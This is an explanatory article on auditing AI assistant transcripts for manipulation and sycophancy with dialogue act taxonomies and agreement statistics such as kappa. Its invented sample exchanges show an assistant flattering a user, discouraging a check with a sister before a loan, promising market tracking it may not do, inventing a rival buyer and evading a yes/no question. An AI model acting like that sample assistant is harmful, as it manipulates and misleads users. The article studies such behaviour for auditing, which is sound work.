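# Using dialogue act analysis to audit manipulation and sycophancy in assistant conversations

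## What dialogue acts are and what the audit looks for

Dialogue act analysis is a method from linguistics and computer science for describing conversations. An annotator divides a transcript into short stretches and labels each with what the speaker is doing, such as asking, informing, promising or praising. Auditors can use the method to look for manipulation and sycophancy in AI assistant transcripts, since both can run through a conversation even when each sentence looks harmless on its own.

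Suppose a user writes, "I might ask my sister before I lend him the money." The assistant replies, "You're a better judge of people than she is, and he did say he needs it tonight." Neither message touches a forbidden subject, but the reply discourages a sensible check by using praise to make it seem unnecessary and a deadline to make it seem too slow. An auditor would want to record that the user announced a plan to consult someone, and that the assistant praised the user, made a comparison without evidence, repeated a deadline and never responded to the plan. The auditor would also want to know what the user did next.

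### Saying, doing and bringing about

The vocabulary for such a record comes from speech act theory. In *How To Do Things with Words*, the British philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three acts in a single utterance. The locutionary act is saying certain words with a certain sense and reference; in the example, "she" refers to the sister. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them, such as warning or ordering, and Austin called this the utterance's illocutionary force. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying them, such as making the hearer believe something, take fright, or trust the speaker more. A man who says "Shoot her!" performs the illocutionary act of urging his hearer to shoot, but he performs the perlocutionary act of persuading him only if the hearer is persuaded.

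A speaker may fail to produce the effect he intended, or produce one he didn't intend. Austin added that almost any utterance can have almost any effect in the right circumstances. For example, a speaker may convince someone that a woman is an adulteress by asking whether the handkerchief in another man's bedroom was hers. So a sentence that an annotator labels "question" may also persuade. An auditor can identify acts from the assistant's messages, but evidence of their effects has to come from the user's later messages or from outside the transcript.

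Austin also sorted illocutionary acts into classes. His student John Searle objected in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* that Austin had sorted English verbs instead, and without a consistent principle. Searle based his own classes on the point of the act, the attitude it expresses and its "direction of fit". He explained direction of fit with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists end up identical, but the shopper has to make his cart match his list, while the detective has to record what is in the cart. Orders and promises are like the shopper's list, and statements are like the detective's.

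| Class | Point of the act | Direction of fit | Attitude expressed | An assistant's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertives | commit the speaker to something's being the case | words to world | belief | "He has asked you for money twice this month." |
| Directives | try to get the hearer to do something | world to words | desire | "Paste his message here." |
| Commissives | commit the speaker to a future action | world to words | intention | "I'll draft a repayment schedule." |
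| Expressives | express a feeling about a state of affairs | none | varies (regret, pleasure, gratitude) | "Congratulations on clearing your own debt." |
| Declarations | make something so by declaring it so | both | none | "I name this version Draft B." |

Searle originally called assertives "representatives". He counted questions as directives because a question tries to get the hearer to perform a speech act. Most declarations depend on an institution, so an assistant cannot marry a couple or dismiss an employee, but naming and defining need only language.

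Austin offered a rough test for telling acts from effects. A speaker can say "I warn you that" or "I argue that", but not "I convince you that". Of the four behaviours that matter most to an audit of assistants, commitment passes the test ("I promise you"), while persuasion, flattery and evasion fail it ("I hereby persuade you", "I hereby flatter you", "I hereby evade your question"). Failing does not prove that a verb names an effect. Searle noticed that nobody says "I hereby boast" or "I hereby threaten" either, although boasts and threats are illocutionary acts. He suspected that such verbs carry a negative assessment, which speakers are reluctant to apply to themselves. Flattery looks like a similar case, because calling praise flattery adds a verdict that it was unearned or served to win favour. An annotator can identify a commitment (an act that binds the speaker to a future action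 or to standing by a claim) largely from the text. The other three need a label and then a further judgment: whether the listener was persuaded, whether the praise was unearned or served to win favour, or whether the question went unanswered.

Even choosing the label takes interpretation, because the same words can perform different acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future," which can be a prediction, a command or a threat. According to the same entry, asking a smoker whether he intends to quit may only reveal a hope that he will, without suggesting that he should. Similarly, one careful annotator might label the reply about the sister as advice against calling her, while another might find only a compliment and a reminder.

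### The terms of an audit

A dialogue act is what a stretch of talk does in a conversation. In *Conversation and its Structure*, a draft chapter of their language processing textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define it as a tag that combines speech acts, a concept from philosophy, with "grounding", the signals by which people show that they have understood each other. In their sample call, a travel agent asks, "And, what day in May did you want to travel?" She is requesting information, and by repeating "in May" she also acknowledges what the client has just told her. Jurafsky and Martin say that these labels can also be used for conversations between people and language models.

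One label is too coarse for a whole message, so annotators label functional segments, the smallest stretches of a message that perform a dialogue act. The assistant's reply about the loan has at least two segments, the comparison with the sister and the deadline. The first both asserts something and praises the user.

Manipulation is influence that conceals its aim or exploits a weakness, and so bypasses the person's own judgment. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark that scores 13,000 four-turn dialogues for 15 manipulation strategies, likewise measures resistance as the ability to keep judging independently. However, a language model plays the "human user" in those dialogues, so the resistance scores describe a model's judgment, not a person's. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) separates identifying manipulation from evaluating its morality. Labelling dialogue acts belongs to the first task,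 because an assistant might use the same sequence of acts to get a user to take prescribed medicine or to send a stranger money.

Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or sparing a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant, and flattery is one form of it. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) defines two narrower varieties, both as changes of position. In factual sycophancy, a model first corrects a user's false claim and then accepts it. In opinion sycophancy, it starts out neutral and then endorses the user's view as its own. Ordered dialogue act labels suit these definitions well because they can show "correct" followed by "agree". They suit the wider notion of sycophancy less well. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes a framework that also counts emotional validation, moral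 endorsement, indirect language, indirect action and acceptance of the user's framing. The same paper calls comparison with known answers the most straightforward way to detect sycophancy. Dialogue act labels can show that the assistant agreed, but someone still has to check whether the user was right.

A content filter is a classifier that flags messages about forbidden subjects, such as violence, self-harm or sexual content. It would not flag the exchange about the loan. A harmful dynamic is a course of conversation that leaves the user worse off, even if no single message breaks a rule. The loan conversation was part of a harmful dynamic if the user skips the call, sends the money and never gets it back. But an auditor cannot tell from the labels alone whether a conversation was harmful, because the same acts may have done no damage if the friend repays the loan the next week.

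### The objection from missing intentions

One philosophical objection to this kind of audit is that a language model produces words without intending anything by them, so it performs no dialogue acts and the annotator has nothing to label. On this view, the model is always in the position of a man who mutters "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" in his sleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that such a man has promised nothing, because he did not mean anything by what he said.

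Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, examine the objection as it applies to assertion. Ants that happened to trace a true sentence in the sand would assert nothing, because they would not intend to speak. On the philosopher Paul Grice's account, the speaker must also intend the hearer to form a belief, to recognise that intention, and to believe partly because of that recognition. Williams and Bayne also discuss Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn's argument that an asserter must have something to lose when its credibility falls. A thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints responds to criticism but has nothing to lose.

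On the other side, Williams and Bayne point out that chatbots move between recognisably different modes, such as asking, recommending, warning and pretending. People who complain that a model "hallucinates" already assume that it presents some of its output as fact and some as fiction. Chatbots also defend, explain and retract their statements when challenged, much as people do. Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters" which, like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day, have some of the capacities that assertion requires, and have those only in part.

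The dispute is still open, and the objection is stronger for some acts than for others. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that even if chatbots could assert, they could not apologise, because an apology needs genuinely first-person beliefs, and repeating other people's first-person language does not supply them. Something similar seems true of promises, since it is doubtful whether a speaker that cannot intend to keep a promise can really make one. A statement about bus times, however, can be useful whoever or whatever produced it.

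Recent experiments do not settle the matter either. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models sentences of the form "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which may be true but nobody can sensibly assert. The models accepted such a sentence more often when the fictional speaker was reading it aloud from a worksheet than when she asserted it, by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on and 40 without. They were therefore sensitive to the act as well as the words, but their reasoning traces suggested that they were applying a remembered rule about the paradox and not thinking about the speaker's state of mind. Since the models were judging somebody else's sentence, the result is more relevant to their fitness as annotators than to whether their own replies are acts.

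An auditor need not settle this dispute, because the label can record what a reasonable addressee would take the words to do, given the conversation so far. Annotators of human talk already work much like this. DIT++'s *Annotation guidelines*, written for one of the standard schemes, tell them to ask what the speaker was trying to achieve, and add that the participants ask the same thing about each other. Neither annotators nor participants can observe the speaker's intentions directly. The label also doesn't certify that the speaker is sincere. On Searle's account, a man who promises without meaning to deliver still expresses an intention, and his act is still a promise. Bunt, writing on the international standard for this kind of annotation, calls a dialogue act "a unit in the description of communicative behaviour", which makes it part of the observer's account of the talk.

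The reply also fits how people use what assistants tell them. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests that the attitudes behind an assertion may make no difference to how hearers gain knowledge from it. A traveller who hears a gate change over an airport loudspeaker goes to the new gate, whether an employee or a computer made the announcement. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, takes the same approach to a model that states "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. He thinks a critic can fault the statement for being worded as knowledge the user can rely on, without attributing a mind to the model.

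This reply means that the audit cannot make findings about motive. Labels might show that an assistant praised a user every time the user thought of asking someone else for advice, but not that the assistant meant to isolate the user. DeVilling offers a rival explanation for patterns of this general kind, which is that human raters prefer confident and agreeable answers, and training on their ratings produces "deception-like patterns" without a deceiver. Labels alone therefore cannot establish the concealed aim, which is one half of the definition of manipulation. Evidence for it would have to come from elsewhere, such as a company's written instructions to its assistant. The other half is easier to trace, because a transcript may contain both the message in which a user admits to being lonely or in debt and the later message that exploits it.

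A smaller drawback is that the actual user may not interpret a message as a reasonable addressee would. A lonely user, for example, may hear a promise where an annotator hears a courtesy. Researchers have to specify in the study's codebook, its written rules, whose interpretation counts.

With motive set aside, the value of the audit depends on three questions. The first is whether annotators can label the relevant acts at all, since insinuation and unearned praise fit awkwardly into classes built around statements, orders and promises. The second is whether two people using the same codebook would assign the same labels. Researchers usually report this as kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The third is whether the labels predict harm, meaning that conversations with a certain pattern of acts leave users worse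 off more often than conversations without it. Annotators could label the acts reliably and the labels might still not predict harm, and data on this third question are scarce. *The Hidden Puppet Master* reports that most existing benchmarks for manipulation and persuasion have no connection to what real people went on to do.

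## What the standard taxonomies can and cannot label

An annotator works from a taxonomy, a fixed list of defined dialogue act labels, and can record only the acts on that list. Linguists and engineers designed the standard taxonomies to study ordinary conversation or to help machines interpret what users say, not to detect manipulation or sycophancy. The three most relevant to assistants are DAMSL, ISO 24617-2 and MIDAS. Researchers mostly use DAMSL in a version adapted to Switchboard, a corpus of telephone calls. ISO 24617-2 is the international standard. Yu and Yu (2019) presented MIDAS, which is for people talking to machines, in *MIDAS, A Dialog Act Annotation Scheme for Open-Domain Human-Machine Spoken Conversations*.

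All three taxonomies can label parts of this invented exchange. A user shows an assistant the forecast for a business he may buy into and asks, "Are these sales figures realistic, yes or no?" The assistant replies, "You think like a real founder. Every great company began with that question. I'll keep tracking the market for you. If you wait, someone else will take this." The assistant praises the user, makes a promise and presses him to hurry, but never answers yes or no.

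### DAMSL and the Switchboard tags

Researchers who gathered in 1994 as the Discourse Research Initiative designed DAMSL (Dialogue Act Markup in Several Layers), according to DialogBank's *DAMSL and SWBD-DAMSL*. The layers let an annotator record several acts for one utterance, which might answer a question, confirm that the speaker has understood and promise something at once. Allen and Core (1997), in *Draft of DAMSL*, offered the scheme as a top-level structure and expected each project to refine it for the phenomena it was studying, as an auditor would by adding a label for flattery.

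The Switchboard version is the best-known refinement. *Dialog Act Modeling for Conversational Speech* (Stolcke, Shriberg and colleagues, 1998) uses 42 acts, which annotators labelled by hand in 1,155 conversations. MATE's *Supported Coding Schemes*, a survey of annotation schemes, reports that nine linguists labelled the corpus, which has over 250,000 utterances and 1.4 million words. All the speakers are human. They are strangers talking on the telephone about one of some 70 set topics, such as air pollution.

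In practice each utterance gets one tag from a flat list. Yu and Yu found only four utterances with two tags among 386,000 (a higher count than MATE's), so almost nothing remained of DAMSL's layers. The list divides statements into opinions ("I think it's great") and non-opinions ("Me, I'm in the legal department"), because people tend to respond to opinions with more opinions and to plain statements with an "uh-huh". It divides questions mainly by their form, and answers by whether they amount to yes, no or something else. Mezza, Cervone and colleagues (2018) object in *ISO-Standard Domain-Independent Dialogue Act Tagging for Conversational Agents* that mutually exclusive tags prevent an annotator from recording, for example, a "no" that also signals a failure to understand. The same restriction is a problem for an audit, because a compliment given in place of an answer both praises the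 user and avoids the question.

The tags also deliberately do not label motive. In their manual for annotators, *Switchboard SWBD-DAMSL Shallow-Discourse-Function Annotation* (1997), Jurafsky, Shriberg and Biasca distinguish speech acts from plans and intentions, which they call "deep discourse structure". A speaker's concealed aim belongs to this deep level, and the tags cover only the shallow level, as the manual's title indicates.

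Some acts are also very rare in the corpus. When Mezza and colleagues converted the Switchboard tags to ISO categories, they got 63 commissives (such as promises and offers) in 126,384 acts, or about one in 2,000. The callers were strangers discussing topics like air pollution, so they had little reason to promise each other anything. A classifier trained on these calls would have seen very few sentences like "I'll keep tracking the market for you."

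### ISO 24617-2

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its standard for dialogue act annotation in 2012, based on an earlier scheme called DIT++. ISO published the current second edition, *Language resource management*, in 2020, and reviewed and confirmed it in 2026.

An annotator using ISO 24617-2 first cuts the transcript into functional segments, then records for each one who is addressing whom, a dimension and a communicative function, which is ISO's name for the label itself. The dimension is the side of the conversation that the act deals with. Acts in the Task dimension deal with what the participants are trying to get done by talking. Other dimensions cover the running of the conversation, including feedback on understanding, turn-taking, playing for time, correcting one's own words or a partner's, and social obligations such as greeting. *Automatic Recognition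 of the General-Purpose Communicative Functions defined by the ISO 24617-2* (Ribeiro, Ribeiro and Martins de Matos, 2020) lists nine dimensions. *The ISO Standard for Dialogue Act Annotation, Second Edition* (Bunt, Petukhova and colleagues, 2020) describes the addition of a tenth, for managing contact between the participants.

Some functions, such as thanking, belong to a single dimension, in this case social obligations. The general-purpose functions can occur in any dimension. They fall into four families: seeking information, providing information, committing the speaker to an action, and directing the hearer to act. These functions form a hierarchy, so an annotator who cannot tell whether a statement counts as an agreement can use the broader label "inform". One segment can have several functions, which removes the main restriction of the Switchboard tags.

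The annotator can then add qualifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues list four: certainty, conditionality, partiality and sentiment. These could mark a hedged claim as uncertain, an offer with conditions attached as conditional, an answer to half a question as partial, and a delighted acceptance as positive. Partiality would be the most useful for detecting evasion, but the current edition no longer seems to include it, since ISO's table of contents lists only conditionality, certainty and sentiment.

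ISO also includes explicit links between acts, which the flat Switchboard list lacks. The meaning of an answer, a correction or an acceptance depends on an earlier act, and the annotator records which one. In an example from Bunt and colleagues, one person offers a cup of coffee and another replies, "That would be wonderful!" The annotator labels the reply as accepting an offer and links it to that offer. Separate links can show that one act gives the reason for another. Even without a label for evasion, an auditor could find possible evasions by searching an annotated transcript for questions that no answer links back to.

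Annotating all this detail takes a lot of work. Ribeiro and colleagues call full annotation "an exhaustive process", and they knew of only one public collection that had it, the DialogBank. At the time, it held 15 English and 9 Dutch dialogues, with fewer than 3,000 segments in total. Mezza and colleagues counted 1,596 dialogue acts in the English part. Three of the English dialogues come from MapTask, in which one person guides another along a route on a map, and three come from TRAINS, another task-based corpus. Four are Switchboard calls, and five are quiz games in which a person played the part of the computer. The English part contains 57 commissives despite its small size, almost as many as the whole of Switchboard.

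Mezza and colleagues also applied a reduced version of the standard to conversations between people and real machines. The data came from the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for "socialbots" that chat about anything. One set has 458 separate user turns, without the bots' replies. The other has 13 whole conversations with one bot, containing 165 acts by users and 310 by the bot. This is too little data to show how often a machine promises or praises, and the socialbots are years older than today's assistants.

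### MIDAS

Yu and Yu thought that labels for human conversation would transfer badly to talk with machines. As evidence, they trained a classifier on Switchboard, and it chose the right label for only 47% of utterances spoken to a dialogue system. People give far more orders to machines than to each other ("dim the light"), and speech recognition garbles some of what they say.

MIDAS has 23 tags, arranged as the leaves of a tree, and an annotator may give a segment at most two. If more than two fit, the annotator keeps those most useful for planning the machine's next move, ranking answers and commands above opinions, statements and questions. Annotators also mentally expand shortened replies into full sentences before labelling them. If the machine asks what someone has read recently and the person says "the great gatsby", annotators treat the reply as "I read The Great Gatsby recently."

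For MIDAS, two annotators labelled 468 conversations between members of the public and Gunrock, the socialbot that won the 2018 Alexa Prize. The labelled data contains about 24,000 segments, 12,900 of them from users and most of the rest from the bot. MIDAS is the largest of these resources in which one speaker is a machine, though Gunrock chatted about books and films and did not advise people on money or health.

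MIDAS is difficult to use for an audit because it was designed to help the machine identify what the user wants, and Yu and Yu trained their classifier only on user segments. They also merged direct requests, indirect requests and suggestions into one "command" tag, reasoning that the machine has less power in the conversation and must follow the user's wishes either way. An auditor is usually interested in the pressure a machine puts on the user, where the difference between suggesting a purchase and telling someone to make it matters.

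Yu and Yu's sample conversation shows another limit. Gunrock tells a user, "i'm actually a pretty big bookworm," and adds that it loves to read when it isn't chatting. The closest tag is "statement non-opinion", which the scheme defines as factual information. The tag fits the form of the sentence but doesn't record that a program claimed a hobby to seem companionable, which an auditor would want to know.

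### Labelling the sales-figures exchange

The table gives one reasonable labelling of the exchange. A "propositional question" is ISO's term for a question that asks whether something is true.

| Segment | Switchboard tag | ISO dimension and function |
|---|---|---|
| "Are these sales figures realistic, yes or no?" | Yes-no question | Task: propositional question |
| "You think like a real founder." | Statement, opinion | Task: inform, with positive sentiment |
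| "Every great company began with that question." | Statement, opinion | Task: inform |
| "I'll keep tracking the market for you." | Offers, options, commits | Task: promise |
| "If you wait, someone else will take this." | Statement, opinion | Task: inform |

Three of the assistant's four sentences get the same Switchboard tag, and "I think these figures are far too high" would get it too. An honest warning and a flattering evasion can therefore have identical tags. Switchboard also has an "appreciation" tag, which would fit "Great question!" well enough, but it suits a reaction to what someone has just said, such as "that's cool", better than praise of the person.

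ISO's sentiment qualifier comes a little closer, but it marks the feeling that accompanies an act, not whom the act praises. "What a lovely morning" could have the same qualifier as a compliment to the user. A dedicated function for compliments would be more useful, but it is unclear whether the current edition has one. Judging by Ribeiro and colleagues' table, the first edition did not, since its social functions were greeting, self-introduction, apology, thanking and goodbye. Bunt and colleagues describe an optional set of extra functions for small talk, with examples such as "How is your mother?" and "Nice to meet you", but no compliments. ISO's table of contents names the group of social functions but not its members, so an auditor should check the full text before assuming that a compliment function is missing. Even if it exists, it would record only that the assistant praised the user,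 not that the praise was flattery.

Annotators could arguably label "Every great company began with that question" a non-opinion, since it has the form of a historical claim. The claim is surely false, but neither scheme has a tag for falsehood, because annotators label what a sentence does, not whether it is true. The sentence also flatters only by implication, by associating the user's question with great companies.

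Both schemes have a label for the promise, and ISO's is more precise because Switchboard puts offers, options and commitments under one tag. But the word "keep" also implies that the assistant has already been tracking the market. An annotator labels the promise but not this implication, which may be the more misleading part if the assistant hasn't been tracking the market.

The last sentence is the hardest to label. It is literally a prediction, but a reasonable user would probably hear advice to act now. A Switchboard annotator has to choose between the opinion tag and the tag for directing someone to act, while an ISO annotator can record both, as an "inform" that is indirectly a "suggest". ISO's conditionality qualifier doesn't apply, despite the "if", because it marks acts that a speaker performs on a condition, and the assistant asserts the whole sentence outright. None of these labels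 shows that the assistant gave no evidence of a rival buyer.

No single tag shows that the question went unanswered, either. An auditor has to infer this from a yes-no question with no answer tag after it or, under ISO, no answer linked to it. But a generous annotator could read "You think like a real founder" as an implied yes and give it Switchboard's tag for affirmative answers that don't contain the word "yes". The labels would then record an answer instead of an evasion.

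### Which behaviours have a label

In the next table, a label is "direct" if it names the behaviour and "near" if it covers some instances of the behaviour but also many other utterances.

| Behaviour | Switchboard | ISO 24617-2 | MIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Near: action-directive | Near: suggest, request; links that mark one act as the reason for another | Near: task command |
| Flattery | Near: appreciation, opinion | Near: inform with positive sentiment | Near: appreciation, general opinion |
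| Commitment | Direct, but shared with offers and options | Direct: promise, accept request | None: falls under "other" |
| Evasion | Near: other answer, or no answer tag after a question | Near: no answer linked to the question | Near: other answer; the user's complaint |

The labels for commitment concern future actions. Commitment can also mean standing by a claim, and ISO's certainty qualifier comes close to labeling that. It would distinguish "These figures are sound" from "These figures might be sound." The Switchboard and MIDAS lists have no equivalent for statements.

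MIDAS does worst at labelling commitments because its designers had little need to label them. When Yu and Yu converted the Switchboard tags to their own, they mapped offers, options and commitments to "other". If a user asks, "Will you remind me tomorrow?" and the assistant says "Sure," the natural MIDAS tag is "positive answer", which doesn't record the promise. Under ISO, the same "Sure" accepts a request, which is a commissive act.

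MIDAS, however, has a tag for evasion that the other two lack. Its "complaint" tag covers users who object to the machine's last response, and one of Yu and Yu's examples is "you didn't answer my question". They found 239 segments whose only tag was "complaint". The tag can reveal an evasion only when the user objects, so it will miss the most successful ones. A user who is pleased to be called a real founder may not notice that he got no answer.

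### What a count of tags reveals about sycophancy

Maitra, French and von der Wense (2025), in *Dialogue Acts as a Lens on Human–LLM Interaction*, applied the Switchboard tags to the output of two language models, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which newer models have long since superseded. They gave each model 30 lines of a Switchboard call and told it to carry on as a person talking to a stranger on the telephone. An automatic classifier then tagged the model's next line and the line the real speaker said at that point.

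Opinion statements made up 36% of Llama 2's lines and 35% of Mistral's, compared with 24% of people's. Statements of fact and other non-opinions made up 18% of each model's lines and 35% of people's. The models also asked more yes-no questions. Maitra and colleagues write that the models produced too few backchannels, such as "uh-huh", but their own percentages don't support this. Backchannels made up 14% of Llama 2's lines, 12% of Mistral's, and 12% of people's.

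The other differences may also be unreliable. Maitra and colleagues drew on 1,000 transcripts but describe the lines behind these percentages only as "selected utterances". Allowing for rounding, seven of the eight percentages for people and Mistral are multiples of one seventeenth, as they would be in a sample of 17 lines. If the sample was that small, the difference between 24% and 35% is four lines versus six.

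The result also depended on how much of the call the models were given. With only ten lines, they kept expressing surprise ("Oh wow, that's surprising"), but they did this much less often with 30 lines. Pretending to be a stranger on the telephone is also a different task from responding as an assistant to someone who asks for advice.

A larger and better sample would still reveal little about sycophancy, because statements of opinion include both flattery and disagreement. "I think your plan is brilliant" and "I think your plan will lose money" both raise the share of opinion statements. A sycophantic assistant might even state fewer opinions than a frank one, if it mostly agreed with the user's. Maitra and colleagues say that their models produced too little agreement, which is, if anything, evidence against sycophancy, but they give percentages for only four acts, and agreement is not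 one of them. They also warn that two lines can have the same tag and still differ substantially in content.

A count of dialogue acts also discards their order, so it would not show a shift from correcting a false claim to accepting it. That shift produces one correction and one agreement, the same totals as when an assistant agrees with a true claim and later corrects a false one, which is not sycophantic.

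Distributions may still help an auditor decide which replies to read. Suppose an auditor runs two versions of an assistant on the same user messages and finds that the newer one agrees more and corrects less. The users' claims are the same in both runs, so the change must come from the assistant. It might have become more sycophantic, or it might have stopped correcting people who were right. The auditor would have to read the replies that changed from correction to agreement to find out which.

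### The labels an audit has to add

Auditors can extend the current ISO standard with what Bunt and colleagues call plug-ins. For instance, a project studying negotiation can add "bid" and "counter-bid" as special cases of "offer". New functions must fit the hierarchy, in which a lower label is a more specific version of the one above it and neighbouring labels exclude each other. New qualifiers must describe something the existing ones don't. Bunt and colleagues had not decided how to handle doctors reassuring or encouraging their patients. They were considering either a plug-in or a new dimension for managing personal relationships. Praise from an assistant seems to raise the same problem.

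Commitment needs the least extra work. ISO's existing functions can identify the promise in the sales-figures exchange. The auditor then has to find out whether the assistant can track a market after the conversation ends, which no one can label from the transcript alone because it depends on the product.

Identifying flattery requires an added label for praise of the user, which would work better as a qualifier than as a function. Praise can come in a statement, a question ("How did you get so good at this?") or an expression of thanks, so a label limited to "inform" would miss some of it. Annotators must also judge separately whether the praise was warranted. For "You think like a real founder", they would check whether anything the user had written gave grounds for it.

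To label persuasion, the standard taxonomies need at least two additions, one for what the assistant is steering the user towards and one for how it does so. In the last sentence of the exchange, the assistant steers the user towards acting now by making an unsupported claim about a rival. The label "Suggest" covers part of the steering but not the use of an unsupported claim.

Annotators can't label evasion on a single segment of a reply, because each segment, such as praise, a promise or a warning, would be acceptable after a straight answer. They should label the user's question instead, and could mark it as answered, partly answered, openly declined or passed over. Open refusals need a separate value because a reply such as "I can't tell from these figures" leaves a yes-or-no question unanswered but doesn't hide that.

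Annotators need more judgment to apply any of these added tags than to apply "inform" or "yes-no question". Two people may agree that a sentence is a statement but disagree about whether its praise was deserved, so high agreement on the standard tags does not guarantee agreement on the added ones.

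## How far annotators agree on dialogue acts

To test a codebook, researchers have two or more people label the same transcript independently, then compare the labels. The simplest measure is the share of segments on which they agree, but luck inflates it. If two annotators choose labels at random, each using "inform" for 90% of an assistant's sentences and "suggest" for the rest, they will still agree on about 82% of them. In *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996), Carletta argued that the various statistics dialogue researchers were using were hard to interpret or compare, and urged them to adopt kappa from content analysis.

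### Kappa, Fleiss' kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To calculate pₑ, the share of items to which one annotator gave a label is multiplied by the share to which the other gave it, and these products are summed over all labels. The denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance, so kappa is the fraction of that improvement the annotators achieved. It is negative if they agree less often than expected by chance.

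Stolcke, Ries and colleagues report in *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech* that annotators agreed on 84% of utterances in the Switchboard telephone calls. Plain statements made up 36% of the corpus, backchannels such as "uh-huh" 19%, and opinions 13%. If every annotator used the 42 tags at the corpus rates, chance agreement is the sum of the tags' squared shares, about 0.19. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19), or 0.80, which matches the published value.

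Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs who agree on an item, averaged over all items. To estimate chance agreement, the researcher pools all the annotators' labels, squares each label's share of the total, and adds the squares. This ignores differences in how often each annotator uses each label.

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead, as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators, even if some skipped items. According to the documentation for GATE, a text annotation toolkit, alpha differs only slightly from a pooled kappa when the labels have no natural order. The larger difference is that alpha can weight disagreements by how serious they are. An auditor could treat a disagreement between "suggest" and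 "request" as minor and one between "promise" and "thanking" as serious. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, think weighted measures may suit many annotation tasks better, but warn that their values are even harder to interpret.

### When kappa misleads

Kappa can be 0 even when two annotators agree almost all the time. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied spoken conversations between people and GPT-4o. A researcher and an LLM annotator, Gemini 2.5 Pro, each labeled 19 transcripts for whether the assistant had asked leading questions. The researcher found them in all 19 and Gemini in 17. They therefore agreed on 17 of the 19 transcripts, but kappa is 0 because the researcher gave every transcript the same label, which makes the agreement expected by chance also 17 out of 19.

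pₒ = 17/19 = 0.895

pₑ = (19/19 × 17/19) + (0/19 × 2/19) = 0.895

κ = (0.895 − 0.895) / (1 − 0.895) = 0

Because the researcher gave every transcript the same label, any 17 the model picked would have produced the same agreement. All of that agreement is expected by chance, so kappa is zero. If the model had matched the researcher on all 19, kappa would have been undefined, because the calculation would have divided zero by zero.

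One remedy is the prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which sets chance agreement to the level expected if both annotators used every label equally often. With two labels, that level is 0.5, so PABAK is 2pₒ − 1, which here gives 0.79.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed another remedy, called AC1. He reasoned that annotators guess only on the items they find hard, and that nearly uniform labels are a sign that few items were hard. AC1 uses kappa's formula but, for two labels, sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the annotators marked as showing the behaviour. Chance agreement is therefore highest, at 0.5, when π is one half, and falls towards 0 as π approaches 0 or 1. In the example, π is 36/38, so chance agreement is 0.10 and AC1 is 0.88.

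| Measure | Chance agreement | Result for the 19 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.895 | 0 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.900 | −0.06 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.898 | −0.03 |
| PABAK | 0.500 | 0.79 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.100 | 0.88 |

Frantzi and colleagues published the kappa and the PABAK, and the other values can be calculated from the same counts. Switching to Fleiss' kappa or alpha doesn't help, because both estimate chance agreement from how often the annotators used each label, as Cohen's kappa does.

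Auditors will often meet this problem, since an assistant may praise users in nearly every conversation but discourage them from seeking outside advice in only one out of hundreds. In either case, a single transcript can change kappa a lot. Two other labels in the voice study both had 94.7% agreement, but one had a kappa of 0 and the other 0.64. An auditor who looked only at kappa might reject a codebook that works.

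However, PABAK and AC1 can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a person finds 10 messages in 1,000 that discourage outside advice, and an LLM annotator finds none. They agree on 99% of messages, PABAK is 0.98 and AC1 is 0.99, although the model missed every case. Kappa is 0, which is the right result here. An auditor therefore needs kappa, one of the adjusted measures and the raw counts: how many items both annotators marked, how many only one marked, and how many neither marked. In the leading-questions example, those counts are 17, 2 and 0. Because the last count is 0, the example doesn't show whether the model can recognise a conversation without leading questions. The auditor could test this by adding transcripts that probably lack them, but agreement on that sample would no longer represent agreement on ordinary traffic.

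### How well people agree

The kappa of 0.80 for Switchboard is high. Stolcke and colleagues cite Carletta's view that values of at least 0.8 are desirable when looking for associations between labels. An auditor looks for such an association when checking whether praise tends to follow a user's plan to consult someone. *Can Prosody Aid the Automatic Classification of Dialog Acts in Conversational Speech?* (Shriberg, Bates and colleagues, 1998) reports 0.81 for the same 42 tags.

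But this average is a poor guide to agreement on the acts an auditor most wants to find. Promises and offers are so rare in these calls that annotators could have disagreed about every one of them without visibly changing the overall figure. The researchers also merged the roughly 220 tag combinations that annotators had originally used into 42, partly so that annotators would agree more often.

The nearest equivalent for ISO 24617-2 is an experiment on DIT++, the scheme the standard drew on. In *Evaluating Dialogue Act Tagging with Naive & Expert annotators*, Geertzen, Petukhova and Bunt (2008) compared six undergraduates with four hours of training to two doctoral students who had used the scheme for more than two years. Both groups labelled 558 utterances from Dutch conversations about train times, a fax machine and a route on a map. The researchers weighted the kappas to give partial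 credit for closely related labels.

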